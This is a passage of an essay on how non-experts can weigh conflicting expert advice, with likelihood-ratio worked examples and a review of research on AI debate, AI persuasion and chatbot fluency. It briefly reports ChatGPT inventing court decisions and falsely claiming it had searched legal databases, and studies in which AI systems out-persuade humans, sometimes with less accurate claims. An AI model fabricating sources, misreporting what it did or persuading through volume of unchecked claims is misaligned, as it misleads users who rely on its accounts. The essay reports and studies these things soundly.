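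The next year, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI systems debate similar questions. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 60 per cent without help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for instance by generating several versions of an argument and using the most convincing one, the judges became more accurate.

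Unlike the patient, those judges could rely on the quotations, because the researchers' software confirmed that the words appeared in the story. In Goldman's terms, this made part of the evidence exoteric. Later experiments removed this help and found much smaller benefits from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews this research and reports that debate doesn't consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters have no text that the judge can't see. One recent study found that it helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

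Carro and colleagues ran their own experiment on ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about. For each, they wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement. The statements in one pair differed on whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s had limited an existing market or only supported exploratory research. Non-experts chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief about the subject, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

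| What participants read | Right before reading | Right after reading |
|---|---|---|
| A debate between two AI systems | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A conversation with one AI system arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after a debate was statistically significant, but the small fall after a consultancy was not. A judge who is right 57.6 per cent of the time still gives odds of only about 1.4 to 1, about the same as colleagues' ratings gave in the Australian and New Zealand workshops. The percentages imply that only about 92 people judged these debates, too few to be confident that their final answers were better than guesses. When a separate group read a debate and then answered a question about a related statement, 58.4 per cent were right, which was not significantly better than chance.

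Two other results may help a novice use such a debate. Judges who felt surer afterwards were right more often. Among all the participants who had read a debate alone or before a group discussion, 61.3 per cent chose correctly, compared with 74 per cent of those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Small groups also did better when the researchers combined their members' separate votes, with 43.1 per cent correct before the debate and 62.5 per cent after it. Discussing the debate together did not improve the results further. A patient could therefore ask a few friends to read the doctors' letters separately and write down their verdicts before talking to each other. Combining their votes can reduce the effect of careless reading, but it can't correct a mistake that the letters lead most readers to make.

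People with strong opinions also seem to gain from hearing both sides. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. They were more accurate after a debate between AI systems than after a consultancy, in which one system argued for a randomly chosen answer. Among people with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after, confidence in their mistaken verdicts rose by 20 per cent with a consultancy and by 9.9 per cent with a debate.

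### Why fluency tells less when an AI system is speaking

Among humans, writing like an expert is some evidence of being one. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call fluency in the language of a subject interactional expertise, which they distinguish from the ability to contribute to the subject. A few people learn to talk about physics without understanding it, but most people who write like physicists have studied physics. The philosopher Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that this connection does not hold for AI chatbots. Developers train them to produce text that resembles existing text, so they can write like experts whether or not what they write is true.

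The likelihood ratio measures how strongly fluent writing indicates that the writer understands the subject. If 90 of every 100 people who understand a subject can write about it fluently, and 10 of every 100 who don't understand it can too, the ratio is 9. If an AI system writes just as fluently when its answer is wrong as when it is right, the ratio is 1, and its fluency is no evidence that the answer is right.

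The test of unanswered points has a similar weakness. A human expert's silence is informative because experts sometimes run out of answers, but a chatbot almost always produces a reply. Magnus recounts how in 2023 a judge fined two American lawyers for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one lawyer questioned whether the decisions were genuine, the chatbot replied that it had looked them up in legal databases, which it could not access. This reply dealt with the objection by Goldman's test, but the lawyer could have discovered the truth by searching for the cases himself.

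Magnus thinks users can reject a chatbot's plainly absurd answers. When he asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it listed Karl Popper as one of the three people the thesis is named after, which anyone can see is wrong from the name itself. But he denies that plausibility makes an answer worth believing. A person who sincerely asserts something is usually not just guessing, but Magnus thinks a chatbot does not distinguish guesses from assertions.

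He also makes a broader and more doubtful claim, that a chatbot can't be an authority at all because it represents only what people have written and not the world they wrote about. He discusses an experiment in which a system trained on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board, though he thinks a chatbot's training material is too mixed for this to help much. His examples come from a 2023 version of ChatGPT, and many current systems can search databases and link to what they find, so a user can check a citation in a minute. But his argument about style holds even if chatbots have become very accurate, since it requires only that their right and wrong answers sound alike.

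In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read an AI system's standard explanations generally overestimated how often its answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. A user who asks for a fuller explanation may therefore become more confident in an answer without learning anything about whether it is right.

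### AI systems against expert persuaders

An AI system can also produce arguments much faster than any person can answer them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated to politics. One group of persuaders consisted of elite debaters who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, helped choose the proposals, and had paid time to prepare.

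| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, in points | Extra shift produced by AI, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople who had done best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI system | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The difference seems to come mainly from quantity. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the elite debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the debaters who had practised against it. The limit also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the human and AI groups, the number of such claims predicted persuasion very closely.

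Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot. The proportion of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The AI systems varied widely in accuracy, and some were more accurate on average than the human persuaders. So a listener who has just been persuaded by an AI system can't tell from the experience whether it was one of the accurate ones.

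An earlier study by several of the same researchers, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), tested 19 AI systems on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training methods and instructions that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. This seems to conflict with Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive debaters led judges to better answers. One difference is that Khan's debaters faced an opponent who had read the same story and could quote it to expose a false claim, while the AI systems in the British study had no opponent.

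The policy proposals had no correct answers, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured influence rather than error. Among participants who rated the proposals again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A novice who waits before deciding may be less swayed by a persuasive conversation, but may also forget some of what they learned from it.

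If one side makes 37 claims and the other has time to answer only 12, the remaining 25 will look like victories to a novice scoring the exchange. Goldman's example assumes that both experts could have answered everything. A novice can make that possible by giving each side the same word limit and asking for its three strongest points. This is especially useful if one side may be using an AI system to write its letters.

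How a system adapts to its user can matter too. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three companies' shares as investments, discuss them with an AI system, and rank them again. The system argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance. For some participants, it matched its speaking style to their personality. For some, it fitted its arguments to their circumstances and values, but used the same evidence and recommended the same ranking.

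Matching the manner of speaking had no reliable effect on decisions. When the system fitted its arguments to the person, 59.2 per cent of participants changed their ranking, compared with 35 per cent when it didn't, and rankings moved towards the one it recommended. These participants felt more influenced but didn't rate the system as more correct or trustworthy. The shares had no right order, so the experiment can't show whether people chose worse. It does suggest that asking oneself "Do I trust this system more than before?" is a poor way to detect its influence. A user who writes down their choice before the conversation can check afterwards whether it changed and, if so, look for a new fact that would justify the change.

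### One AI system arguing alone, or two opposed

When two copies of the same AI system argue for opposite answers, neither is the more experienced debater. This removes much of Levy's objection, because if one case holds up better, the reason is more likely to lie in the cases themselves. Some of the objection remains, because developers train systems to be truthful, and a system may argue less forcefully for an answer it would normally reject. Carro and colleagues had to instruct their debaters to stick to their assigned positions so that they would not drift into agreement. Even so, people who read these debates were right only 57.6 per cent of the time.

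In the consultancies, the researchers assigned the single system an answer to defend, and that answer was wrong half the time. A system that answers a user's question normally defends the answer it rates most likely, which may be right far more often. In the same study, several AI systems judged the same pairs of statements without any instructions about what to believe, and most of the commercial ones were right about 85 to 93 per cent of the time before they read a debate. People would have done better on these questions by accepting such a system's answer than by reading a debate and deciding for themselves.

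This comparison favours the plain answer because the questions were settled and the systems had probably seen the answers in training. On a question that still divides the experts, nobody knows how accurate a system's plain answer is, and a debate at least shows the user what the other side would say. The systems gained little from reading debates. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79 per cent, a drop that was not statistically significant. A user who gives the transcript to another AI system and asks who won can't assume that its verdict will be better than the answer it would have given without the transcript.

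The shop owner could arrange a debate about whether her van is tax-deductible. She would open two conversations with the same system, tell one to argue that it is and the other to argue that it isn't, and allow each three points of no more than 100 words. Each point should quote a rule and give its source. She would then show each side the other's case and ask for a reply. Both sides should write at the same time, because Carro and colleagues cite evidence that judges can favour whoever speaks second. Finally, she would look up every quoted rule on the tax office's website to check that it exists and covers vans like hers. If only one side's rules do, she has learned this without having to judge who argued better.

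She can also test whether debates are worth the trouble. She can run one on each of her 40 settled tax questions, pick a winner before looking at the tax office's ruling, and compare her score with the system's score when it simply answers. If the plain answers are right 34 times and her verdicts 28 times, she should use the plain answers for questions of that kind. She could still hold a debate when the system's answer changes from one attempt to the next, mainly to learn which rules to look up.

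## Weighing the five kinds of evidence together

The patient with the torn cartilage now has all five kinds of evidence, and they don't all favour the same doctor. Goldman gives no formula for combining them. He compares them only in passing, for example when he allows a novice to go by the experts' interests if there is no other reason to prefer either expert. He warns that even track records provide no algorithm for settling every dispute.

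But the likelihood ratios he uses for a second expert's agreement also work for the other kinds of evidence, and multiplying them is easy. The hard part is choosing the ratios and noticing when two pieces of evidence are really the same piece.

### The patient's evidence

Suppose the evidence is more mixed than in the earlier examples. The physician expects exercises to work and the surgeon expects them to fail. The patient begins by thinking them equally likely to be right, which is odds of 1 to 1, and then considers four kinds of evidence:

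- **Track records (E).** Among the 20 earlier patients, the doctors disagreed about ten, and the physician was right about eight of those. This favours him by 4 to 1.
- **Ratings (C).** The doctors' certificates are equally good, but colleagues who know both think more highly of the physician's judgement. The patient guesses that they would do so in 60 of every 100 disputes in which he was right and 30 of every 100 in which he was wrong, a ratio of 2.
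- **Agreement (B).** Three other specialists examine the knee separately. Two expect exercises to fail and one expects them to work. If each is right about 60 per cent of such knees, each opinion has a ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. One opinion on each side cancels out, which leaves 1.5 in the surgeon's favour.
- **Arguments (A).** The physician answered slightly more of the surgeon's points than she answered of his. But both have debated this treatment at conferences for years, so the patient gives him only 1.2.

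Multiplying gives 4 × 2 ÷ 1.5 × 1.2 = 6.4, so the physician is about 86 per cent likely to be right.

Only the figure for the records comes from counting. For the others, the patient has to imagine 100 similar disputes and guess how often the evidence would turn up if the physician were right and how often if he were wrong. Nobody can do this precisely, so a few round ratios are enough: 1.2 for a hint, 2 for a moderate reason and 4 for a strong one. A ratio of 10 or more needs evidence that would be very surprising if the expert were wrong.

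### Counting the same evidence twice

The result of 6.4 is too high if the colleagues prefer the physician because they have seen how the 20 patients did. Their preference would then mostly reflect the record, which the patient has already counted.

The patient should therefore ask how much the ratings add once the record is known. Colleagues who have seen such good results might prefer the physician in 90 of every 100 disputes where he is right and 75 of every 100 where he is wrong. The ratings then have a ratio of 90 ÷ 75, or 1.2, instead of 2. The odds that he is right fall to 4 × 1.2 ÷ 1.5 × 1.2, or about 3.8 to 1, which is a probability of 79 per cent.

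The order in which the patient counts the evidence makes no difference. If the ratings come first, they count at their full ratio of 2, and the record then contributes a ratio of only 2.4 because it partly explains the ratings. Either way, the combined ratio is 4.8.

Evidence that goes against the record can be worth more than it would be alone. If the colleagues had seen the physician's 20 results and still not preferred him, they would presumably have had some reason for discounting those results. They would fail to prefer him in 10 of every 100 disputes in which he was right and 25 of every 100 in which he was wrong, a ratio of 2.5 in the surgeon's favour.

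Other kinds of evidence can overlap too. A surgeon's certificate partly reflects her examiners' agreement with her, so a novice who counts both the certificate and the examiners' support may be counting one school of thought twice. A recommendation from a proven expert can also involve double counting, depending on whose record supports it. If the physician's old teacher recommends him and has excellent results of her own, her recommendation rests on different patients from his, so it adds more than praise from colleagues who have only read his results.

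Overlap matters most when a novice has many weak signs. Six signs with a ratio of 1.5 each would give odds of about 11 to 1 if they were independent. If all six come from one favourable newspaper profile, the odds are only 1.5 to 1.

### How interests enter

The patient has not yet taken into account the surgeon's fee for operating. The fee affects how often the surgeon recommends operations that patients don't need, and so how much weight her recommendation deserves. It would be a mistake to give the fee a ratio of its own, because it is not evidence about the knee.

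A record normally includes the effect of an expert's fee, but here the surgeon was predicting the recovery of patients she was not treating, so she had nothing to gain. She was right about 12 of the 20. If she is equally accurate about patients who recover and patients who don't, her prediction that exercises will fail has a ratio of 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. If the fee leads her to predict failure for half of the patients she would otherwise have expected to recover, she will predict it for 80 of every 100 patients for whom exercises fail and 70 of every 100 for whom they work. Her ratio then falls to about 1.1, and the odds for the physician rise from 3.8 to about 5 to 1.

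The physician was right about 18 of the 20, so his prediction that exercises will work has a ratio of 90 ÷ 10, or 9. But he may own a share in the exercise clinic. If that leads him to promise recovery to half of the patients he would otherwise expect not to recover, he promises it to 95 of every 100 who do recover and 55 of every 100 who don't. His ratio then falls to about 1.7, and the odds drop from 5:1 to about even.

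These figures are rough because they treat the doctors' errors as independent, but they show that the same temptation weakens a good expert's advice far more than a mediocre one's. The surgeon's opinion was weak evidence even without the fee, so the fee could not weaken it much. A novice who discounted each doctor's opinion by the same amount would miss this.

### Which figure matters most

The patient can find out which estimates matter by changing them one at a time and leaving the rest alone.

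| What changes | Odds that the physician is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.8 to 1 | 79% |
| The ratings add nothing to the record | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| The arguments count for nothing | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| The specialists' opinions count for nothing | 5.8 to 1 | 85% |
| Two more specialists side with the surgeon | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| The physician was right about six of the ten disputed patients instead of eight | 1.4 to 1 | 59% |
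| There is no record, so the ratings count in full | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| The surgeon's fee affects her advice | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| The fee affects her advice and a share in the clinic affects his | about even | 49% |

The guesses about ratings and arguments hardly matter. The record matters a great deal, since different outcomes for just two patients would have lowered the probability from 79 to 59 per cent. The physician's possible share in the clinic matters even more. So the patient should ask him about the clinic and try to find more past cases rather than seek another round of letters.

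### An AI system against a doctor

Suppose a woman who takes medicine for high blood pressure hurts her back on a Friday evening. A doctor tells her by phone that she can take ibuprofen for a week. An AI system tells her that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and, combined with some blood pressure medicines, harm the kidneys, so she should check first. She wants to take something in about an hour.

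| Kind of evidence | AI system, within an hour | Doctor, within an hour | What usually takes longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track record (E) | A test on ten or twenty questions with known answers | Almost nothing | Seeing how either one's advice turned out |
| Ratings (C) | Published test scores, if they cover the same version | The public register of licences | The opinion of someone who has seen the doctor's work |
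| Agreement (B) | Answers from other developers' systems | A pharmacist or a medical advice line | An examination by a second doctor |
| Interests (D) | The same question asked with the opposite hope | What the doctor gains from the advice | Commercial influences that a developer keeps secret |
| Arguments (A) | Sources that the user can open and read | The doctor's reasons, if the doctor answers the phone | A written exchange between the two sides |

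She starts by checking the AI system's record. An official medicines website lists which drugs people shouldn't combine, so she picks five pairs with a warning and five without, and asks the system about each in a fresh conversation. It warns her about all five dangerous pairs and two of the harmless ones. With the usual correction for a small sample, its warnings have a likelihood ratio of 6/7 ÷ 3/7, or 2.

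She can't test the doctor, so she has to guess how reliable the doctor's approval is. If doctors approve ibuprofen for 95 of every 100 patients it suits and 19 of every 100 it doesn't, the doctor's approval multiplies the odds that it suits her by 5. Starting from even odds, the AI system's warning and the doctor's approval together put the odds that ibuprofen is wrong for her at 2 ÷ 5, or a probability of 29 per cent. So far the doctor's approval is stronger evidence than the AI system's warning, mainly because the AI system warns people too readily.

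A second AI system, from a different developer, gives the same warning. Because such systems share many errors, she gives this a ratio of only 1.2, and the probability rises to 32 per cent. She asks the first system again, this time saying she is sure ibuprofen is fine, and it still warns her, so it wasn't just echoing her worry. Then she reads the leaflet that came with her blood pressure medicine, which tells patients to ask before taking ibuprofen. This confirms that the system didn't invent the warning, but the leaflet shouldn't get a ratio of its own, because the system probably learned the warning from leaflets like this one.

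The leaflet makes her wonder whether the doctor knew about her medicine. She remembers that he was on call, didn't have her notes and never asked what else she was taking. He would therefore have approved ibuprofen whether or not it was safe with her medicine, so his approval has a ratio of 1 on this question. The odds that ibuprofen is wrong for her become 2 × 1.2, or 2.4 to 1, which is a probability of 71 per cent.

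The biggest change came from a fact that required no medical knowledge. Experts who seem to disagree have sometimes answered different questions because they had different information. The difference could also favor the doctor. If he had her notes and a recent kidney test in front of him, he knew something she never typed into the AI system, and she would learn much less about her own case from its warning about patients in general.

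When two AI systems disagree, their track records are easier to get and the other kinds of evidence tend to be weaker. Suppose the shop owner has already put her 40 settled tax questions to both systems. They disagreed about twelve, and one was right about nine of those. With one imaginary success added to each side, the odds are 10 to 4, or 2.5 to 1, in its favour. Both developers publish high scores, both systems may tell her what she would like to hear, and a third system may share an error with either one. She would do better to spend the rest of the hour reading the tax rule that each system relies on.

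### Ready-made checklists

Most people won't multiply ratios, and several writers have drawn up simpler procedures. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2011) offers criteria that she thinks anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply. *Expertise and public policy* (Thomas and Buckmaster 2013) suggests five questions, close to Goldman's, for members of Australia's parliament and their staff. *How to think about journalism in a world of experts*, by the Norwegian journalist Jon Kåre Time (2025), turns Goldman's list into rules of thumb for reporters.

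| Goldman's kind | Anderson | Thomas and Buckmaster | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments (A) | Does the expert respond to objections? | Can I make sense of the arguments? | Who answers the other's points in a debate? |
| Agreement (B) | Do the trustworthy experts agree? | Who has the numbers? | Do most experts agree, and how did they come to? |
| Ratings (C) | A ranking with eight levels | A separate framework of levels of expertise | Degrees, awards, citations |
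| Interests (D) | Treated as one sign of dishonesty | Are there interests or biases? | Money, but also status and loyalty to a school of thought |
| Track records (E) | Past dishonesty, not past accuracy | What are the track records? | How often was the expert right? |

Anderson's ranking puts laypeople at the bottom. Above them come people with a science degree, scientists from other fields, and those with a relevant skill, such as statisticians. Then come people with a doctorate in the field, active researchers, researchers whose work others build on, and the field's leaders. The ranking helps a novice discount a campaigner with a degree in another subject. But Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, cites an objection by the philosopher Melissa Lane that it helps much less when several disciplines can claim expertise on the same question, such as whether young children should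 go to school during a pandemic. The surgeon and the physician are in this position. The top levels also depend on citations, grants and prizes, which members of the field give each other, so a novice who counts both a high rank and the field's agreement may be counting the same approval twice.

Anderson goes beyond Goldman by looking at how experts behave. She distrusts those who avoid peer review, refuse to share their data without a good reason, or take their findings to the press before their colleagues have seen them. She also distrusts anyone who keeps repeating a claim after others have refuted it. In her example, someone who denies evolution says that there are no fossils of creatures between two species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils leading from a four-legged animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A reader who knows nothing about whales can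 see that this is no answer, although the philosopher Johnny Brennan doubts that novices can spot such failures reliably.

Anderson's criteria leave out how often an expert has been right, which is the strongest evidence in the knee case. Without it, the ratings, the specialists' opinions and the arguments give odds of 1.6 to 1, and she advises suspending judgement when experts haven't reached a consensus. The omission does much less harm in her main example, climate change, because almost all the experts agree.

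Time's rules are the most useful on agreement, because they cover how experts came to agree. He reports three conditions proposed by the philosopher Boaz Miller: the experts apply the same standards of evidence, they rely on several different lines of evidence, and they come from varied social backgrounds. He also retells a case from the sociologist Harry Collins. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, decided that pregnant women with HIV should not receive the drug AZT, and pointed to a large scientific literature on its dangers. Such papers existed, but according to Collins, anyone who could search a medical database would have seen that most were out of date and very few were still appearing. A novice who counts papers should therefore also look at their dates.

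Thomas and Buckmaster add a preliminary step of identifying the fields that bear on the question before looking for experts in them. They also argue that their five questions are more reliable in combination. This is true if the answers rest on different evidence, but much less so if they all depend on a single reputation.

In *Science, Misinformation, and the Role of Education* (2022), Jonathan Osborne and Daniel Pimentel propose a still shorter procedure for school science. Pupils ask whether a source is credible or has a conflict of interest, then whether it has the right expertise, and finally whether the relevant experts agree. This suits people who can't judge the scientific arguments themselves. Asking about interests first saves time when the source is selling something. But a pupil who stopped at a conflict of interest would also reject some of the best evidence, such as a drug company's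 admission that its own product doesn't work.

None of these procedures specifies how much each answer should count, and simply adding up the ticks can mislead a novice. Suppose the record favours the physician by a factor of 4, while the ratings, the specialists and the arguments favour the surgeon by factors of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.2. The surgeon wins by three ticks to one, but her three advantages multiply to only about 2.2, so the odds still favour the physician by about 1.9 to 1. A novice who uses a checklist should at least mark each answer as weak or strong.

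### When to act, wait or ask someone else

How sure a novice needs to be depends on what each mistake would cost. A precaution is worth taking if:

odds that the danger is real > cost of a needless precaution ÷ cost of ignoring a real danger

The woman with the sore back might decide that harming her kidneys would be 20 times as bad as a night of extra pain. She should then avoid ibuprofen if the chance of danger is above about 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 20. Her estimate was 29 per cent even when she gave the doctor's word its full weight, so she should call a pharmacist before taking any. She could have reached that decision without testing the AI system. The same reasoning would not justify giving up her blood pressure medicine because an AI system warned her about it, since stopping a prescribed medicine can be the more dangerous choice.

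The patient with the torn cartilage could waste six months on exercises or have a needless operation. If these mistakes seem equally bad, odds of 3.8 to 1 that exercises would work are more than enough to justify trying them. But a patient who would lose their job after six more months of pain might consider the wasted months five times as bad as the needless operation. That patient should have the operation, even though they believe the physician is probably right that exercises would work.

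Bennett explains why this is not irrational. He distinguishes believing what an expert says from accepting the expert's recommendation, which also requires confidence that the advice fits one's own values. In his example, a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer believes everything her doctor tells her about the possible treatments, but she can reasonably doubt the doctor's recommendation if she thinks the doctor doesn't understand what matters most to her. The five kinds of evidence bear mainly on the facts, so a novice should ask the experts for their predictions as well as their advice.

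A third opinion is worth getting if it could change the decision. At odds of 3.8 to 1 in favor of exercises, another specialist like the first three could lower the odds only to about 2.6 to 1, and a patient who considers both mistakes equally bad would still choose exercises. For a patient who needs odds of 5 to 1, the same specialist could change the decision to exercises by raising the odds to 5.8 to 1. Without the record, the odds would be only 1.6 to 1, and someone whose opinion had a ratio of 2 could reverse the first patient's decision.

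Anderson's advice to suspend judgement until the experts agree suits a newspaper reader, who can usually leave a question open. It is also right for a patient whose odds stay close to even, or whose conclusion depends on something they can't find out, such as the physician's share in the clinic. But the patient still has to act by the end of the month. Without a view on who is right, they can choose the option that would do the least harm if it turned out to be wrong, preferably one they can reverse. That favours the exercises, since nobody can undo an operation. After six weeks, the patient can compare the result with what each doctor told them to expect by then.

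## Whether a novice can apply the tests without being an expert

The patient made progress because some useful facts, such as how many exercise sessions they had attended, needed no medical knowledge. Levy thinks that such facts run out in long public disputes, where people most need help. He combines his objections to the separate kinds of evidence into a general argument that applying the tests to such a dispute takes some of the expertise that novices lack.

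### Levy's general argument

The argument has five steps:

1. The tests are sound in themselves. Reliable experts do tend to have better records, more support from colleagues and fewer distorting interests.
2. In a live dispute, each side claims to pass the tests and has an explanation for any it seems to fail. A minority, for example, will say that the majority are copying each other.
3. Judging these explanations takes knowledge of the field, such as how far its members ought to rely on one another.
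4. A novice who judges them anyway is deciding a question beyond their competence. Even experts are unreliable when they do this outside their own field, and novices can hardly expect to do better.
5. A novice who realises that they reached a verdict in this way has a reason to distrust it.

The comparison with experts comes from work on epistemic trespassing. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) says that experts need enough evidence to answer their field's questions and enough skill to interpret it, and that trespassers lack one or both in the field they judge. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who claimed that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds. When researchers tested these claims and found no such benefits, Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud and careless science.

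Levy extends Ballantyne's idea to laypeople, whom Ballantyne leaves aside. Levy objects to people reaching their own verdict on a question they aren't competent to judge, but not to their asking questions about another field or accepting its experts' word. He grants that a novice who reaches such a verdict misleads fewer people than a famous chemist would, but thinks the novice's verdict is no more reliable than the chemist's.

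According to Levy, people on both sides of a dispute already use the tests, but only to extend their trust from sources they believe to new ones. Fox News viewers and *New York Times* readers both see an expert's institution named, and both leave the checking to an outlet they trust. Someone who trusts the wrong outlet can therefore follow Goldman's list carefully and still choose the wrong expert. Levy admits that "trust well" may not be very useful advice, but he thinks it is correct.

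An invented example shows how the same piece of evidence can lead two careful people to disagree. A reliable academy endorses 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, while a corrupt academy endorses 30% of true claims and 60% of false ones. Ruth and Tom both think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and then they hear that an academy has endorsed it.

- Ruth is 90 per cent sure that the academy is reliable. For her, the endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 0.84 ÷ 0.15, or 5.6, so she becomes 85 per cent sure of the claim.
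- Tom thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the academy is reliable. For him, the ratio is 0.36 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.65, so his confidence in the claim falls to 40 per cent.

Both have reasoned correctly from their starting beliefs. But Tom could correct a mistaken starting belief if he could check the academy's record. Suppose that a reliable academy's forecasts come true 90 per cent of the time and a corrupt one's only half the time. If Tom sees five forecasts come true, his odds that the academy is reliable rise from 1 to 9 to about 2 to 1. The same endorsement would then make him 73 per cent sure of the claim. The record gives Tom a reason to trust a source he used to distrust, rather than just extending trust he already had. This works only if he accepts the results, since five successes won't change his mind if he thinks the academy faked them.

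### Novices who start with the wrong opinion

Johnny Brennan argues that people with wrong opinions need Anderson's criteria most but are the least likely to use them correctly, because they lack the necessary knowledge and their biases make them resist correction. For example, a patient who already believes that surgeons operate for money will notice the surgeon's fee but may never ask who owns the exercise clinic.

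Brennan suggests that novices should assess themselves as they assess experts, though he is only cautiously optimistic about this. A patient could ask how their earlier choices of doctor turned out, and whether they want one answer to be true. The weakness is that a biased patient has to check themselves. One partial safeguard is to decide in advance how much each finding will count. Before asking any specialists, the patient can write down that each one's opinion will have a ratio of 1.5 for whichever side it supports.

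Novices also differ in what they judge badly. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, argue that Goldman's framework assumes competent and unbiased novices. They draw on a review of research by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, who found that people normally judge messages by signs much like Goldman's. These include a source's past performance, its access to the facts, its incentives and the view of the majority. People also depart from this pattern in systematic ways:

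- Some misjudge the content of a message, for example because they had little schooling or are too confident in their existing beliefs.
- Some misjudge its source, for example because they dislike the speaker's political side.
- Some misjudge both. Many people who refuse vaccines have trouble assessing the evidence on safety and also distrust the public agencies that present it.

This weakens any claim about what "the novice" can do. A person who struggles with arguments (A) but judges people well may do well with ratings (C) and numbers (B). A well-educated partisan may follow every argument but dismiss any source from the other side. The first person should spend little time on the doctors' letters, and the second should ask someone with different politics to recommend a few sources.

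Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo add that experts have to address all these people at once, usually with a single message, because issuing several would make them look inconsistent. During the COVID pandemic, some public campaigns simply urged people to wear masks, while others explained how and when to wear them. A novice who finds that simple advice left out a complication shouldn't assume the experts were hiding it. It is better to look for the version they wrote for other professionals.

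### Fields without settled methods

How well the tests work may also depend on the field. Trubody (2015), in *A Paradigm for Your Thoughts*, borrows the historian Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a shared understanding of which problems matter and what counts as evidence. He thinks Goldman's tests work extremely well in fields with one dominant paradigm, such as evolutionary biology, but fail in fields with several competing paradigms, such as economics, because the experts there don't agree on what good work is.

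His example is a seminar at the International Monetary Fund in 2006, where the economist Nouriel Roubini predicted a financial crisis and Anirvan Banerji explained why he disagreed. A layperson in the audience could have compared them as follows:

| Kind of evidence | Roubini | Banerji |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments (A) | Comparisons with past crises in many countries | Indexes that tend to move before a recession |
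| Agreement (B) | Most economists disagreed with him | Most economists agreed with him |
| Ratings (C) | Professor at New York University | Co-founder of a research institute on economic cycles |
| Interests (D) | Known as a pessimist | Works in an industry that gains from confident investors |
| Track record (E) | Had already predicted recessions that didn't come | Credited with predicting earlier American recessions |

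The layperson would probably have chosen Banerji, and a severe recession began at the end of 2007. Trubody concludes that the tests can leave a novice undecided or worse off.

One wrong result doesn't show that a test is useless, since even good evidence sometimes favours the wrong side. Banerji also said only that his indexes had not yet reached the danger level, and the recession was still more than a year away. But Trubody reports a finding that would have helped the layperson more than comparing the two men. The economist Prakash Loungani found in 2001 that forecasters had failed to predict 97 per cent of 60 recessions a year ahead. Even if those forecasters never raised a false alarm, they would predict continued growth before every year of growth and before 97 of every 100 recessions. Their forecast of growth is therefore almost no evidence that growth will continue, with a ratio of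 100 ÷ 97, or about 1.03.

A layperson who knew this would have given very little weight to the majority against Roubini. They would also have given little weight to Roubini if he issued the same warning every year. So the track record test still works in economics if the novice applies it to the whole field, but they would learn that none of these experts could tell them much about the next recession. This fits Trubody's own advice that people should expect less of experts in unsettled fields.

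### What novices can judge without expertise

Goldman called his paper exploratory and said that it neither argued for outright scepticism nor answered every sceptical worry. He noted that novices differ in how much they know, and that some may know almost as much as some experts. He claimed only that novices can sometimes have good reason to prefer one expert over another, so a few cases are enough to support his claim.

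Levy seems to grant that such cases exist. He says that the tests filter out some unreliable testimony, that reminders to check credentials or funding sometimes help, and that extending trust adds some value. A novice who uses the tests to reject a fraud has correctly judged something about that person without expertise. Levy also advises people to believe a field's own experts over trespassers unless there are clear signs that the field is corrupt, such as a bad track record for the whole field. If an outsider can recognise a bad record, the track record test does not always require expertise. Levy also accepts in a footnote that deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than working one out from scratch.

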